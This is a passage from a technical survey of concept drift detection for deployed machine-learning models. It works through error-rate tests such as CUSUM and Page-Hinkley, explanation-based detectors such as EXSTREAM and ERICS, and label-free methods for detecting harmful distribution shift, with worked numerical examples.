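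The best false alarm rate depends on how often the concept changes. Ross and colleagues reversed the labels of the GAUSS data after 50 or 200 examples and averaged the results over 10,000 streams. With the early change, a linear classifier reached 63% accuracy when false alarms came every 100 examples and 59% when they came every 600. With the later change, accuracy was 71% at both settings. On the electricity data, the linear classifier was most accurate with a false alarm every 100 examples, at 86%, and fell to 85% with one every 1,000. Ross and colleagues took this as a sign of frequent changes. Another explanation, suggested by Žliobaitė's random alarms, is that frequent restarts help on these data whether or not anything has changed.

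EWMA charts also work for numerical predictions. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) charts the average of the largest absolute errors, with λ typically between 0.15 and 0.25. The chart reacts only to increases, because a decrease doesn't indicate harmful drift.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954 and adds up small excesses until they become convincing. For a signal x_t whose mean should be zero, it computes

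g_t = max(0, g_(t−1) + x_t − δ)

and raises an alarm when g_t exceeds a threshold λ (unrelated to the λ of EWMA). Suppose x_t is the error indicator minus an expected rate of 0.10, with δ = 0.05 and λ = 10. While the model is stable, the sum tends to lose 0.05 per example and returns to zero again and again. After a jump to 30%, it gains 0.15 per example and reaches 10 after about 67. If the error rate rises to only 14%, the sum still tends to fall, so δ sets the smallest increase that CUSUM can accumulate.

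The Page-Hinkley test is a variant that replaces the known baseline with the running average x̄_t. It adds up x_t − x̄_t − δ, where x_t is now the plain error indicator, and raises an alarm when the total is more than λ above its lowest value so far. With the same settings and 1,000 stable examples, the alarm comes after about 70 examples, slightly later than CUSUM's because the new errors also raise the average. A longer history makes the average steadier and the alarm slightly faster, the opposite of what happens in DDM. Both tests have the drawback that the user has to choose δ and λ, and Pesaranghader and colleagues note that the results are sensitive to them.

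### Errors on rare classes

An overall error rate can hide a serious failure on a rare class. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent, and a model misclassifies 2% of legitimate payments and 20% of fraudulent ones. Its overall error rate is 2.18%. If a new method of fraud raises the share of missed frauds to 80%, the overall rate rises only to 2.78%. If this happens after 10,000 stable examples, DDM would need about 12,500 more to raise an alarm, and the model would miss about 100 frauds in that time.

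DDM-OCI, a version of DDM for imbalanced classes, instead tracks recall on the rare class, here the share of frauds that the model catches. About 1,000 payments contain ten frauds, and the model would now miss eight of them on average. At the old rate, the chance of missing seven or more out of ten is below 0.1%. The monitor could therefore react more than ten times sooner, though it still has to wait for frauds to occur and for somebody to label them.

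A detector that tracks only recall can also miss drift. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (2015) points out that a stream can go from imbalanced to balanced classes without changing recall or precision (the share of fraud alerts that are correct). The following figures give an example with 1,000 payments before and after a change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 100 | 500 |
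| Frauds caught | 80 | 400 |
| Legitimate payments flagged as fraud | 20 | 100 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Share of legitimate payments flagged | 2.2% | 20% |

The model now wrongly flags a fifth of legitimate payments, but a monitor of recall and precision would not detect the change. The paper's own detector, Linear Four Rates, therefore tracks recall and precision for each of the two classes, and raises an alarm if any of these four rates changes significantly. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) uses this detector as the first layer of a two-layer system. Bayram and colleagues describe such systems as using a second test to confirm or reject each alarm from the first. This helps limit the extra false alarms that come from tracking several rates.

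With more classes, a local failure is even easier to miss. If a model's error rate is 5% on each of ten equally common classes and rises to 25% on one of them, the overall error rises only to 7%. Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, note that drift may also affect only part of a class, such as one cluster of its examples, and can then be very subtle. A separate monitor for each class would not isolate such a cluster, and dividing the classes further would leave each monitor with fewer labelled examples, so drift would take longer to detect.

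## EXSTREAM and detectors that track a model's explanations

An error rate measures how often a model is wrong, but not which features drive its predictions. Some detectors therefore monitor explanations of the predictions. If a fraud model used to rely mostly on the payment amount and now relies mostly on the country, the concept has probably changed, and the operator also learns which features are involved.

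### Attributions

An attribution is a number that measures how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. Most of these detectors use Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction and the one it would make without any feature values.

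Suppose a fraud model uses only the amount and the country. For one payment, its predictions are as follows.

| Known features | Predicted probability of fraud |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Amount only | 0.30 |
| Country only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.70 |

The amount adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes after the country, so its attribution is the average, 0.35. The country adds 0.10 or 0.40, which gives 0.25. The two attributions add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.70 and 0.10. In general,

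f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_n

where φ₀ is the baseline prediction without any features and φ_j is the attribution of feature j.

IME (Interactions-based Method for Explanation) and SHAP, a later and more widely used method, both compute attributions of this kind. To simulate an unknown feature, they typically fill in values from other examples. The exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of features, and 20 features have about a million subsets, so IME estimates the attributions from a random sample. IME can also describe a whole model by averaging the contributions of each possible feature value.

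### How EXSTREAM works

Demšar and Bosnić (2018), in *Detecting concept drift in data streams using model explanation*, introduced a detector that works with any classifier. Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, call it EXSTREAM and describe three steps:

1. At regular intervals, explain the current model's decisions with IME.
2. Measure how far the new explanation lies from earlier ones.
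3. Feed this distance to an ordinary change detector such as DDM or ADWIN.

An earlier version of the method, described in *Visualization and Concept Drift Detection Using Explanations of Incremental Models* (Demšar, Bosnić and Kononenko, 2014), uses a model that learns from every labelled example and forgets the oldest ones when it reaches a maximum size. After every g examples, the program explains the whole model and computes the average cosine distance between this explanation and all the others since the last alarm. A Page-Hinkley test monitors this average. After an alarm, the program rebuilds the model from the last g examples and discards the stored explanations.

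The cosine distance between two vectors a and b is

1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine distance depends on the vectors' directions but not their lengths. The distance from (0.35, 0.25) to (0.70, 0.50) is zero, because the amount and the country matter in the same proportion in both. The distance from (0.35, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.35) is about 0.05, and to (0.05, 0.55) about 0.35. Demšar and colleagues chose this measure because they considered the direction of an explanation more important than its size.

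### Results on STAGGER and SEA

Demšar and colleagues tested the early version with a naive Bayes classifier on 4,500 examples of the STAGGER data. The concept changed around examples 750, 1,800 and 3,600, each time gradually over 50 to 150 examples. The detector found all three drifts without a false alarm, but noticeably later than a DDM-style test on the error rate.

Some of this delay is inherent in the method. A wrong prediction raises the error rate immediately, whereas the explanation changes only after the model has learned from enough new labels. The interval g adds to the delay. If g is 100 and the Page-Hinkley test needs three large distances, the alarm comes at least 200 examples after the drift begins.

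The second stream, SEA, had 60,000 examples with inputs from 0 to 10. The label was positive if two of the three features added up to no more than a threshold, which changed from 8 to 9, then to 7 and finally to 9.5. The researchers gave 10% of the examples noisy labels. The test on the error rate detected every drift, while the test on explanations either missed drifts or raised false alarms, depending on its settings.

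Demšar and colleagues blame the small size of the changes. If the inputs are uniform, the first drift changes the correct label of 8.5% of them and the last about 21%, so the last is not especially small. The choice of distance may also have contributed, because the same two features determine the label throughout, with equal weight, and a new threshold may barely change the direction of the explanation.

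They concluded that this form of the method was not a viable alternative to existing detectors. It was slow to compute and depended on three settings: the model's maximum size, the interval between explanations and the alarm threshold. An announcement by the computer science faculty in Ljubljana, FRI (2017), describes a later version with several measures of dissimilarity, tested on artificial streams from a new generator. Demšar and Bosnić then reported that their finished detector outperformed the baseline methods in drift detection, accuracy, robustness and sensitivity. The poor results of 2014 therefore don't establish how well EXSTREAM itself works, but they show that the idea depends heavily on how the detector compares explanations.

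### Why a frozen model hides real drift

Many deployed models are frozen between occasional retrainings. A frozen model's attributions depend only on the model, the input and usually a fixed sample of reference data, not on the true label. So if p(x) stays the same, the distribution of attributions does too, even if p(y|x) changes.

In change A, the true boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.6. The frozen model still predicts 1 for an input of 0.55, and its average prediction is still 0.5, so that input's attribution remains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A tenth of the predictions are now wrong, but no attribution has changed.

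Once the model has learned the new boundary, its prediction for 0.55 becomes 0 and its average prediction 0.4, so the attribution becomes −0.4. If the detector divides the range of inputs into ten equal intervals and stores one attribution for each, the old explanation consists of five values of −0.5 and five of 0.5, and the new one of six values of −0.4 and four of 0.6. The cosine distance between them is 0.18, and an ordinary detector could easily pick up this rise from zero.

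The operator can compute explanations without labels, but EXSTREAM can detect real drift only if the model keeps learning from labels. Late labels therefore delay the alarm, as they do with DDM.

Virtual drift does affect a frozen model's attributions. Before change B, half the inputs have an attribution of −0.5 and half 0.5, and afterwards all have 0.5. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) detects such shifts with a classifier trained to tell old attributions from new ones. The test statistic is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random new example a higher score than a random old one. This would be 0.75 for change B and 0.5, no better than chance, for change A. One advantage over testing the raw inputs is that drift in a feature the model ignores causes no alarm, because that feature's attribution is zero.

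Attributing the model's loss instead of its predictions avoids this limit. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) demonstrates this with a deployed model whose squared error changes under concept drift. In change A, the loss for an input of 0.55 rises from 0 to 1 even though the model is frozen, so the loss attributions change too. But computing the loss requires the true label, so this method needs labels just as an error-rate detector does.

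### When the inputs change but the explanation may not

A coarse summary of the attributions may stay the same even when p(x) changes. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained tree-based models on several datasets, including criminal records and consumer spending, and then added noise to the inputs. They ranked features by mean absolute SHAP value and compared the top features before and after adding the noise. The top features and their order could stay stable while performance fell, and in some cases false positives rose sharply for protected groups.

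A list of top features discards most of the information in the attributions. If the average contributions of three features go from (0.40, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.32, 0.31, 0.30), the order stays the same even though the third feature's contribution has grown by 50%. Averaging over all examples can also hide a change that affects only one group. The result is therefore mainly evidence against this kind of summary, and a test on the full distribution of attributions might have done better.

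In other cases, the explanation changes before the predictions get worse. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, studied frozen models that classify graphs, which are networks of nodes and edges. Each positive graph contained at least one of two patterns, and either was enough to identify it. When drift eroded the first pattern, a model could still classify correctly from the second, but its attributions shifted there immediately. The predictions failed only when the second pattern degraded too.

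The researchers compared the timing of the alarms with when coverage began to fall. Coverage is the share of cases in which a set of likely labels contains the true one, and the sets were designed to do so 90% of the time. In a stream of 130 steps in which nodes of the first pattern gradually disappeared, the median alarm came 13 steps before coverage fell. This lead varied greatly between models. Of 30 models trained in the same way, 18 could classify well from the second pattern alone, and their median lead was 29 steps. For the other 12, the alarm typically came slightly after coverage fell.

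When both patterns collapsed at once, there was no useful early warning. When the density of background edges changed, coverage failed in all 30 runs, and the signal that measures total attribution on important edges never raised an alarm. A second signal, which tracks how attribution is spread across edge types, did detect this change. All these drifts altered the inputs, so the early warnings are consistent with the limit on frozen models.

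### False alarms from redundant features

A model that keeps learning has the opposite problem: its explanations can change while the concept stays the same. Suppose a chemical plant has two thermometers that always agree. A fault detector relies on the first, with average attributions of (0.4, 0). After retraining on new data from the same concept, it relies on the second, and the attributions become (0, 0.4). The cosine distance between them is 1, the largest possible for vectors without negative values, but the detector's predictions and accuracy haven't changed.

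Such switches can happen whenever several models fit the data equally well. Small differences in the training sample or in the order of the examples can then determine which features a model uses. Some learners reduce the problem by spreading the weight over redundant features, which keeps the attributions near (0.2, 0.2).

The alarm is false because the concept has not drifted, but the change in the model may still matter to the operator. A fault in the second thermometer used to be harmless and would now corrupt the predictions. The operator could distinguish this case from real concept drift by checking the error rate before discarding old training data.

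### Spurious correlations

A model can also rely on a feature that happens to accompany the label. If nearly all photographs of wolves in the training data show snow, an image classifier may learn to recognise snow instead of wolves. Lalletti and Teso argue that such spurious correlations can hide drift from every kind of detector. As long as wolves appear with snow, a model that relies on snow keeps about the same error rate, and its explanations still point to the snow, even if the wolves' other features change. A test on the data may also miss the drift, because the hidden factor behind the correlation can make the old and new distributions more alike.

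To test this, they used a STAGGER stream of 40,000 examples with a drift after every 10,000. They then relabelled every green or square object as 1, whatever the current concept. They combined EXSTREAM with DDM, ADWIN or Page-Hinkley, used SHAP for the explanations, and tried three simple models.

EXSTREAM missed most of the three drifts. With naive Bayes and DDM it raised one alarm, which came late, and with a support vector machine it detected one drift. Logistic regression did better, with three detections and one false alarm. The 2014 version found all three drifts on an unaltered STAGGER stream, but that stream was shorter and the settings differed.

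The altered labels add a distraction and also shrink the drifts themselves. The first STAGGER concept is "small and red", and the second is "green or square". If all combinations of size, colour and shape are equally common, a switch from the first to the second normally changes the label of 59% of examples, but only 7% with the altered labels. A switch from the second to the third concept, "medium or large", changes 30% instead of 48%. Some of the missed drifts were therefore small in the data that the detector received. Lalletti and Teso still count them as misses because they judge detectors by the relation that would hold without the spurious correlation.

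Their second stream was the electricity data, with the label set to 1 whenever demand in New South Wales exceeded 0.45 on a normalised scale. EXSTREAM again missed drifts in most settings. With ADWIN it raised far too many alarms, because the researchers had lowered the alarm threshold to make up for its poor sensitivity. These results are weaker evidence because nobody knows when the electricity data drifted. The three reference times, at examples 3,109, 18,712 and 37,187, came from HDDM, itself an error-rate detector. A "false alarm" here is therefore an alarm that HDDM did not raise, and a "miss" may be HDDM's own false alarm.

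The experiments didn't run DDM or ADWIN directly on the errors or the data, so the claim that spurious correlations affect all detectors is supported by argument rather than by results. The claim is plausible for a model that depends entirely on the spurious feature, but a model that also uses other features would still make some new mistakes after a drift.

### Asking a person to correct the explanation

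Lalletti and Teso propose a corrected version, ebc-EXSTREAM, which asks a person for help when an explanation looks suspicious. It first scales the attributions of the latest prediction into weights w_j that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ w_j ln w_j

The entropy H is low when a few features have most of the weight. For three features, H is 0.39 if the weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and 1.10 if they are equal. If H is below a threshold, the program shows the explanation to an expert, who marks any spurious features. The program then adds training examples with random values for those features, which weakens their correlation with the label, and retrains the model.

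This version detected several more drifts in time but still missed some. It needed 13 to 106 requests for feedback on the STAGGER stream, depending on the setting, and at most 5 on the electricity data. Even 106 requests are only about one per 380 examples.

The entropy check can't distinguish a spurious feature from a simple concept. The third STAGGER concept depends only on size, so a perfect model would put all its weight on size and trigger a request. The expert also needs to know the current concept. When "green or square" is the true rule, an expert who marks colour and shape as spurious would push the model away from the right features. Lalletti and Teso describe their experiments as preliminary and consider only spurious correlations that stay constant. If the correlation changes, earlier feedback may become outdated.

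### ERICS and the model's parameters

A detector can also monitor the model's parameters without computing attributions. Haug and Kasneci (2020), in *Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams*, introduced ERICS, which describes each parameter with a probability distribution. Their example is a probit model, a linear classifier with one parameter per feature. Each parameter has a mean μ, its current estimate, and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty in that estimate.

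After each batch of labelled examples, ERICS adds the change in entropy to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions. For a single parameter of the probit model, the absolute value of this sum simplifies to

½ · | (σ_new² + (μ_new − μ_old)²) / σ_old² − 1 |

Suppose σ stays at 0.1. If the mean moves from 0.50 to 0.52, the result is 0.02, and if it moves from 0.50 to 0.80, the result is 4.5. The second move is 15 times as large but its result is 225 times as large, so ordinary small updates contribute little.

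ERICS averages this signal over recent batches and raises an alarm if the average has risen by more than a threshold over a fixed period. After an alarm, it sets the threshold to the size of the rise it just observed, because the model will keep changing while it adapts. The threshold then shrinks a little faster with every batch. At the suggested setting, it falls to about 60% of its starting value after 100 batches, 13% after 200 and 1% after 300. In a long stable period, almost any rise in the average can therefore cause a false alarm.

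On nine streams with artificial drifts, ERICS had an average delay of 28 batches, compared with 29 for an EWMA chart, 79 for ADWIN and 162 for DDM. But Haug and Kasneci tuned ERICS's settings for each dataset and left the other detectors at their defaults. They also used the probit model for ERICS and a decision tree for the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of watching parameters.

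In a further experiment, the model distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s, and halfway through the stream the researchers switched which digit counted as positive. ERICS located the drift by raising separate alarms for individual pixels, most often where the average 3 and the average 8 differ most.

ERICS has the same two weaknesses as EXSTREAM. It can't detect real drift when the model is frozen, because the parameters don't change. If the model learns to use the second thermometer instead of the first, two parameters change even though the predictions stay the same.

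### CDLEEDS and local changes

*Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Braun and colleagues, 2022) presents CDLEEDS, a detector with a different purpose. A bank that explains its credit decisions needs to know which explanations are still valid after a model update, and recomputing them all takes a lot of computation. CDLEEDS can tell that at least one attribution has changed without computing any of them, because attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline. In the fraud example, this difference is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. If an update lowers the prediction to 0.50 and leaves the baseline at 0.10, the sum falls to 0.40, so at least one attribution must have changed.

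Checking every past example after every update would still take too long, so CDLEEDS groups similar recent examples in a tree. Each group at the end of a branch stores the differences between prediction and baseline for up to 200 examples, and a t-test compares the older half with the newer half. A significant difference raises an alarm for that group only, so the method can find drift that affects one cluster of payments. The tree also drops groups that no longer receive examples.

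In an experiment with 100 examples from each of four datasets, Haug, Braun and colleagues recomputed SHAP values only when CDLEEDS reported a local change or assigned the example to a new group. This avoided 56% of the calculations on the electricity data, 80% on census data, and about 96% on the other two datasets. The resulting values stayed close to the true ones on average.

CDLEEDS tests only the sum of the attributions. If they change from (0.35, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.35), the sum is still 0.60 and CDLEEDS raises no alarm. In the two-thermometer example, this prevents a false alarm about the concept but leaves the operator with an outdated explanation, which CDLEEDS was meant to prevent.

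CDLEEDS combines the p-values of all groups to detect drift in the whole stream. Haug, Braun and colleagues compared it with other detectors on 11 streams. They scored each detector by averaging its recall (the share of drifts it detected) and the share of its alarms that were correct. CDLEEDS scored 0.58, ADWIN and an EWMA chart 0.56 each, ERICS 0.55 and DDM 0.44. The top scores are close, and ADWIN had a better average rank than CDLEEDS. The measure is lenient, because a detector that raised an alarm at every example would have perfect recall and score at least 0.5. CDLEEDS took about 2.3 milliseconds per update and ERICS 3.7, compared with less than 0.15 for the error-rate detectors.

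### Performance, structure and fidelity

These detectors assume that an explanation reflects how the model works. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, distinguishes three things an operator could monitor: the model's performance, the structure of its explanations, and their fidelity. Structure includes properties such as how many features share the weight in an explanation. Fidelity is how far the features named in an explanation determine the model's output.

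Ozechi trained an isolation forest, which flags unusual examples without using labels, on the first 60% of a set of card transactions, then kept it fixed for four later periods of 59,054 transactions each. In each period, more than half the features had shifted, but two tests found no change in the relation between features and fraud. To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced the five most important features of each transaction with their typical values from the training data and recorded how much the model's score changed. Replacing randomly chosen features changed the score far less.

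| Frozen model | First period | Fourth period |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (F1 score, which combines precision and recall) | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Structure (share of weight on the top five features) | 18% | 17% |
| Fidelity (relative change in score) | 3.5% | 3.2% |

Ozechi concludes that all three need separate monitoring. The case is strongest for structure, which barely moved while performance fell by about a quarter. A detector that compared only the overall shape of the explanations would have had little change to detect. The evidence for monitoring fidelity is weaker. Fidelity fell together with performance, so the study has no example of explanations that became misleading while the model still performed well. The drop was also small, and part of it could come from the measure itself, because replacing new values changes the score less if they happen to lie closer to the typical ones.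 The study covers one dataset, one model type and one explanation method.

Ozechi also applied the frozen model's explanations to models retrained on newer data. Replacing the features in those explanations still changed a retrained model's score, but only 72–77% as much as replacing the features in its own explanations. An operator who needs accurate explanations should therefore compute new ones after each update, even if the old ones look similar.

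### Explaining a drift after detecting it

Explanations are also useful after another detector has raised the alarm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasting, uses changes in SHAP values to look for the cause of a drift and decide how to respond. The alarm can then come from a faster or more reliable signal, such as the error rate, and the computationally intensive explanations are needed only occasionally.

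It is sometimes better to explain a model other than the deployed one. In *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) train a model to capture the drift, then explain that model. This model could be a classifier that tells old examples from new ones. If it receives both inputs and labels, it can learn in change A that an input between 0.5 and 0.6 is old if its label is 1 and new if its label is 0. Its attributions would then point to the region that changed, even though the deployed model is frozen and its attributions haven't changed.

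EXSTREAM combines both uses, since the features whose attributions changed also explain the alarm. That explanation describes the model, and it describes the world only as far as the model does. In the plant with two thermometers, EXSTREAM would correctly report that the model had switched from one thermometer to the other, but an engineer who mistook this for a change in the plant would look for a fault that doesn't exist.

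## What can be detected without labels

Error-rate detectors and tests of p(y|x) both need true labels, which cost money and may arrive late or never. *Flexible and Efficient* (2025) points out that an operator who buys labels to check a model has wasted them if the model turns out to be stable.

The model's own decisions can also affect which labels arrive, as with the lender's rejected applicants. A bank that blocks every payment its model flags rarely learns which blocked payments were legitimate. If the model starts to block 100 legitimate payments a day instead of 10, the error rate on the labelled payments doesn't rise. Prati and de Faria distinguish this from a delay in labels, because it makes the measured error biased and not just out of date.

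A model's performance can fall a long way while its operator waits for labels. According to Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data*, the accuracy of Instacart's model for predicting which products are in stock fell from 93% to 61% when shoppers began stockpiling during the COVID-19 pandemic. A lender whose labels take a year could use a similarly degraded model for months without knowing. Many operators therefore monitor drift in the features instead, although *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the correlation between feature drift and performance loss as weak.

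### Why unlabelled data can't reveal the error

For any set of inputs and any fixed yes-or-no classifier, the true labels could all match the predictions, making the error zero, or all be the opposite, making it 100%. The inputs, predictions, confidence scores and anything else a program can compute from the inputs and the model are the same in both cases. A deterministic detector without labels must therefore raise an alarm in both cases or in neither, and one that uses random numbers has the same chance of raising an alarm in each.

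Old labelled data doesn't solve the problem. A model that was always right until yesterday could still be always right today or could have become always wrong, and the two cases can differ only in today's labels. Without those labels, a detector with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first case has at most a 5% chance of detecting the failure in the second. More inputs or a better statistic wouldn't change this. Today's labels could also disagree with any subset of the predictions, so the unlabelled data is compatible with every error rate in between.

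*Change with Delayed Labeling* (Žliobaitė, 2010) studied when drift can be detected if labels arrive late. An adapted table in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* classes a change in p(x), the distribution of the inputs, as observable and a change in p(y|x), the distribution of labels given the inputs, as important. Real drift, a change in p(y|x), is therefore important but unobservable when p(x) stays constant. As *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams* (Krempl and Spiliopoulou, 2013) summarises it, unlabelled data can reveal real drift only if the change in p(x) is related to the change in p(y|x).

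That relation has to come from an assumption about how the world changes. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that, with a suitable assumption, a detector can find more than input drift.

### Assuming that only the inputs change

The simplest assumption is that all drift is virtual. The operator can then predict the new error from old labels. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of inputs below 0.5 and 20% of inputs above it, with half the old inputs on each side. Its overall error is 11%. If 90% of the new inputs lie above 0.5, the expected error is

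0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%

The objection is that this assumption rules out change A from the start and can't be confirmed with unlabelled data. The method also needs old labelled examples wherever the new inputs fall. If the new inputs lie between 1 and 2, the operator has no old error rate to use.

### Assuming that only class frequencies change

Another assumption, called label shift, is that p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common but may still cause the same symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton et al., 2018) shows how to estimate the new class frequencies from the model's predictions.

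Take the fraud model that flags 2% of legitimate payments and catches 80% of frauds. If a share π of payments is fraudulent, the share it flags is

0.02(1 − π) + 0.80π

At 10% fraud, the model flags 9.8% of transactions. If the flagged share rises to 17.6%, solving for the fraud rate gives 20%, which implies an overall error of 5.6%. With more classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class. The matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means only that the model flags them at different rates, so even a biased or inaccurate model can work. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (Evans and G'Sell, 2020) uses the same label-shift assumption to detect such a change quickly in an unlabelled stream.

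But the flagged share could rise for another reason. Suppose fraud stays at 10%, but more customers travel abroad and the model now flags 10.7% of legitimate payments. The flagged share is again 17.6%, but the error is 11.6%, about twice the estimate. Some such cases may be detectable from the inputs, because under label shift the new inputs must be a mixture of the old classes in different proportions. But a good match wouldn't prove that the labels follow the old rule.

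### Assuming that real drift also changes the inputs

Most label-free drift detectors rely on the assumption, described by Cerqueira and colleagues, that drift in the features or predictions indicates a possible loss of performance. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) gives the usual justification, that p(x) and p(y|x) often change together. For instance, when fraudsters switch methods, their payments may look different and also become harder to classify.

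Monitoring inputs for drift is often reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the effect on the model will be. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour classifier on images from two new sites. Both sites differed greatly from the original one, for example in their scanners or stains, so an input monitor would have raised the same alarm at both. However, performance fell substantially at only one of them.

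### The distribution of predictions

Comparing the distributions of old and new predictions can limit monitoring to input changes that affect the model. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) gives an example with the model f(x, y, z) = xz + y + z, where y is a feature.

| | Inputs (x, y, z) | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Old | (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) | 3, 8, 15 |
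| New | (3, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) | 9, 8, 6 |

Each feature takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in both windows, so tests on single features detect no drift. The predictions change because the features occur in different combinations. Drift in a feature that the model ignores causes no alarm, as with attributions.

Prediction drift can matter even if accuracy is unaffected. Shanbhag and colleagues mention a lender that might approve a whole quarter's loans in one month because the mix of applicants has changed. Predictions can also stay the same while the inputs change in a way that will matter later. If a camera slowly rotates on a broken hinge, a robust face detector may give the same answers for a while before it fails.

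### Confidence and margin density

Many classifiers also output a confidence score with each prediction. If these scores are well calibrated, their average estimates the model's accuracy. Suppose the score is 95% on four-fifths of the inputs and 60% on the rest, so the estimated accuracy is 88%. If the two groups become equally common, the estimate falls to 77.5%. This assumes that the scores are still calibrated on the new inputs.

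MD3 (Margin Density Drift Detection) tracks the share of inputs that fall in the classifier's margin, the band around its decision boundary where its predictions are least certain. It estimates how much this share normally varies and flags possible drift when the share moves too far from its usual value. It then requests labels to check whether accuracy has fallen, so it needs labels only occasionally.

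Margin density can distinguish harmful from harmless input drift. Suppose the margin extends 0.05 on either side of the boundary. For the perfect model, whose boundary is at 0.5, the margin contains 10% of inputs both before and after change B, so MD3 raises no alarm. If the model's boundary is at 0.55 instead, change B doubles the share of inputs in the margin from 10% to 20% and also doubles the error. An input monitor would raise an alarm in both cases.

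The method fails when the model is confidently wrong. The linear model from the section on DDM ignores the first coordinate, and it goes from always right to always wrong when that coordinate turns positive. If the second coordinate keeps its old distribution, the distributions of predictions and confidence don't change at all. The method therefore misses a total failure that a test on the inputs would detect, because the inputs have clearly drifted.

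### Models that disagree

Another approach looks for inputs where several models that fit the old data give different answers. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes Detectron, which trains a small group of models to disagree with the deployed model on new inputs while still fitting the old labels. If disagreement is much easier to achieve on new inputs than on held-out old ones, Detectron reports a harmful shift.

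Suppose all the old inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the true boundary is at 0.5. Models that fit the old labels can't disagree much on new inputs from the same range. But a decision tree can predict either class for inputs between 1 and 2 and still fit all the old data, so models can easily disagree there.

Disagreement therefore measures how little can be inferred from the old data about the new inputs. The deployed model may still be right between 1 and 2, because the true labels there may continue the old pattern. In change A, the new inputs come from the same range as the old ones, so disagreement does not increase and Detectron detects nothing.

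### STUDD's student and teacher

STUDD needs labels only at the start. It trains one model, the teacher, on an initial labelled batch, then trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's predictions. For each new input, it records whether the two models disagree and feeds this sequence to an ordinary drift detector. Gomes (2021), in *Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, states the hypothesis behind the method, which is that a drift has occurred if the student becomes worse at imitating the teacher.

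Suppose the teacher's boundary is at 0.55 and the student's is at 0.56. They disagree on 1% of inputs under the old distribution and on 2% after change B. A detector would need many examples to confirm such a small rise, but STUDD can collect them without waiting for labels, because every input provides an imitation error.

For fixed models, the imitation error depends only on p(x), so change A doesn't affect it. The student can also imitate the teacher perfectly while the teacher is wrong. If both ignore the first coordinate in the linear example, they agree on every input before and after the teacher's accuracy collapses. The imitation error can also rise while the teacher still works well, if inputs become more common in a region where the student has seen few examples.

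### Testing for harmful shift

The signals described so far show that something has changed, but an operator usually wants to know whether the model has become worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) therefore tests whether the model's running risk has exceeded its normal risk by more than a chosen tolerance. Risk is the average loss, which for a classifier can be the error rate.

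Some of these tests define the running risk as the average since deployment, which reacts slowly to change. If the error jumps from 5% to 15% after 10,000 examples and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, even a test with perfect information would need another 2,500 examples for the average to cross the 7% limit.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, build a test of this kind from a second model that estimates the first one's errors:

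1. Train the second model on labelled data to predict how large the deployed model's error will be on each input.
2. On other labelled data, choose one threshold for the true error and one for the estimated error, so that the inputs above the second threshold are mostly those above the first.
3. In deployment, track the share of inputs whose estimated error is above its threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when this share has risen by more than sampling error and the tolerance can explain.

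The error estimator can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most of the bad cases above most of the good ones, which may be easy if the deployed model performs poorly on one recognisable group.

Suppose the estimator flags 10% of the old examples, made up of 8% that have a high error and 2% that don't. If it later flags 18%, and false flags still make up at most 2% of all examples, then at least 16% must have a high error. The test assumes that false flags don't become more common than in the old data. If they rose to 10% of all examples, only 8% would have a high error and the alarm would be false.

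When the assumption holds, the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long it runs. The guarantee doesn't cover missed drifts. In change A, the inputs and therefore the flags stay the same, so the assumption can hold while the test misses the rise in error.

Amoukou and colleagues first tested the method on 7,273 artificial shifts, which they created by leaving most examples of some group out of the training data and gradually reintroducing them in deployment. The test detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These shifts suited the method because they increased the share of a group that the model handled badly. The two versions were also scored against different sets of harmful shifts. For each version, a shift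 was counted as harmful if the same test with true labels would have raised an alarm, which gave 2,971 harmful shifts for the first version and 1,218 for the second.

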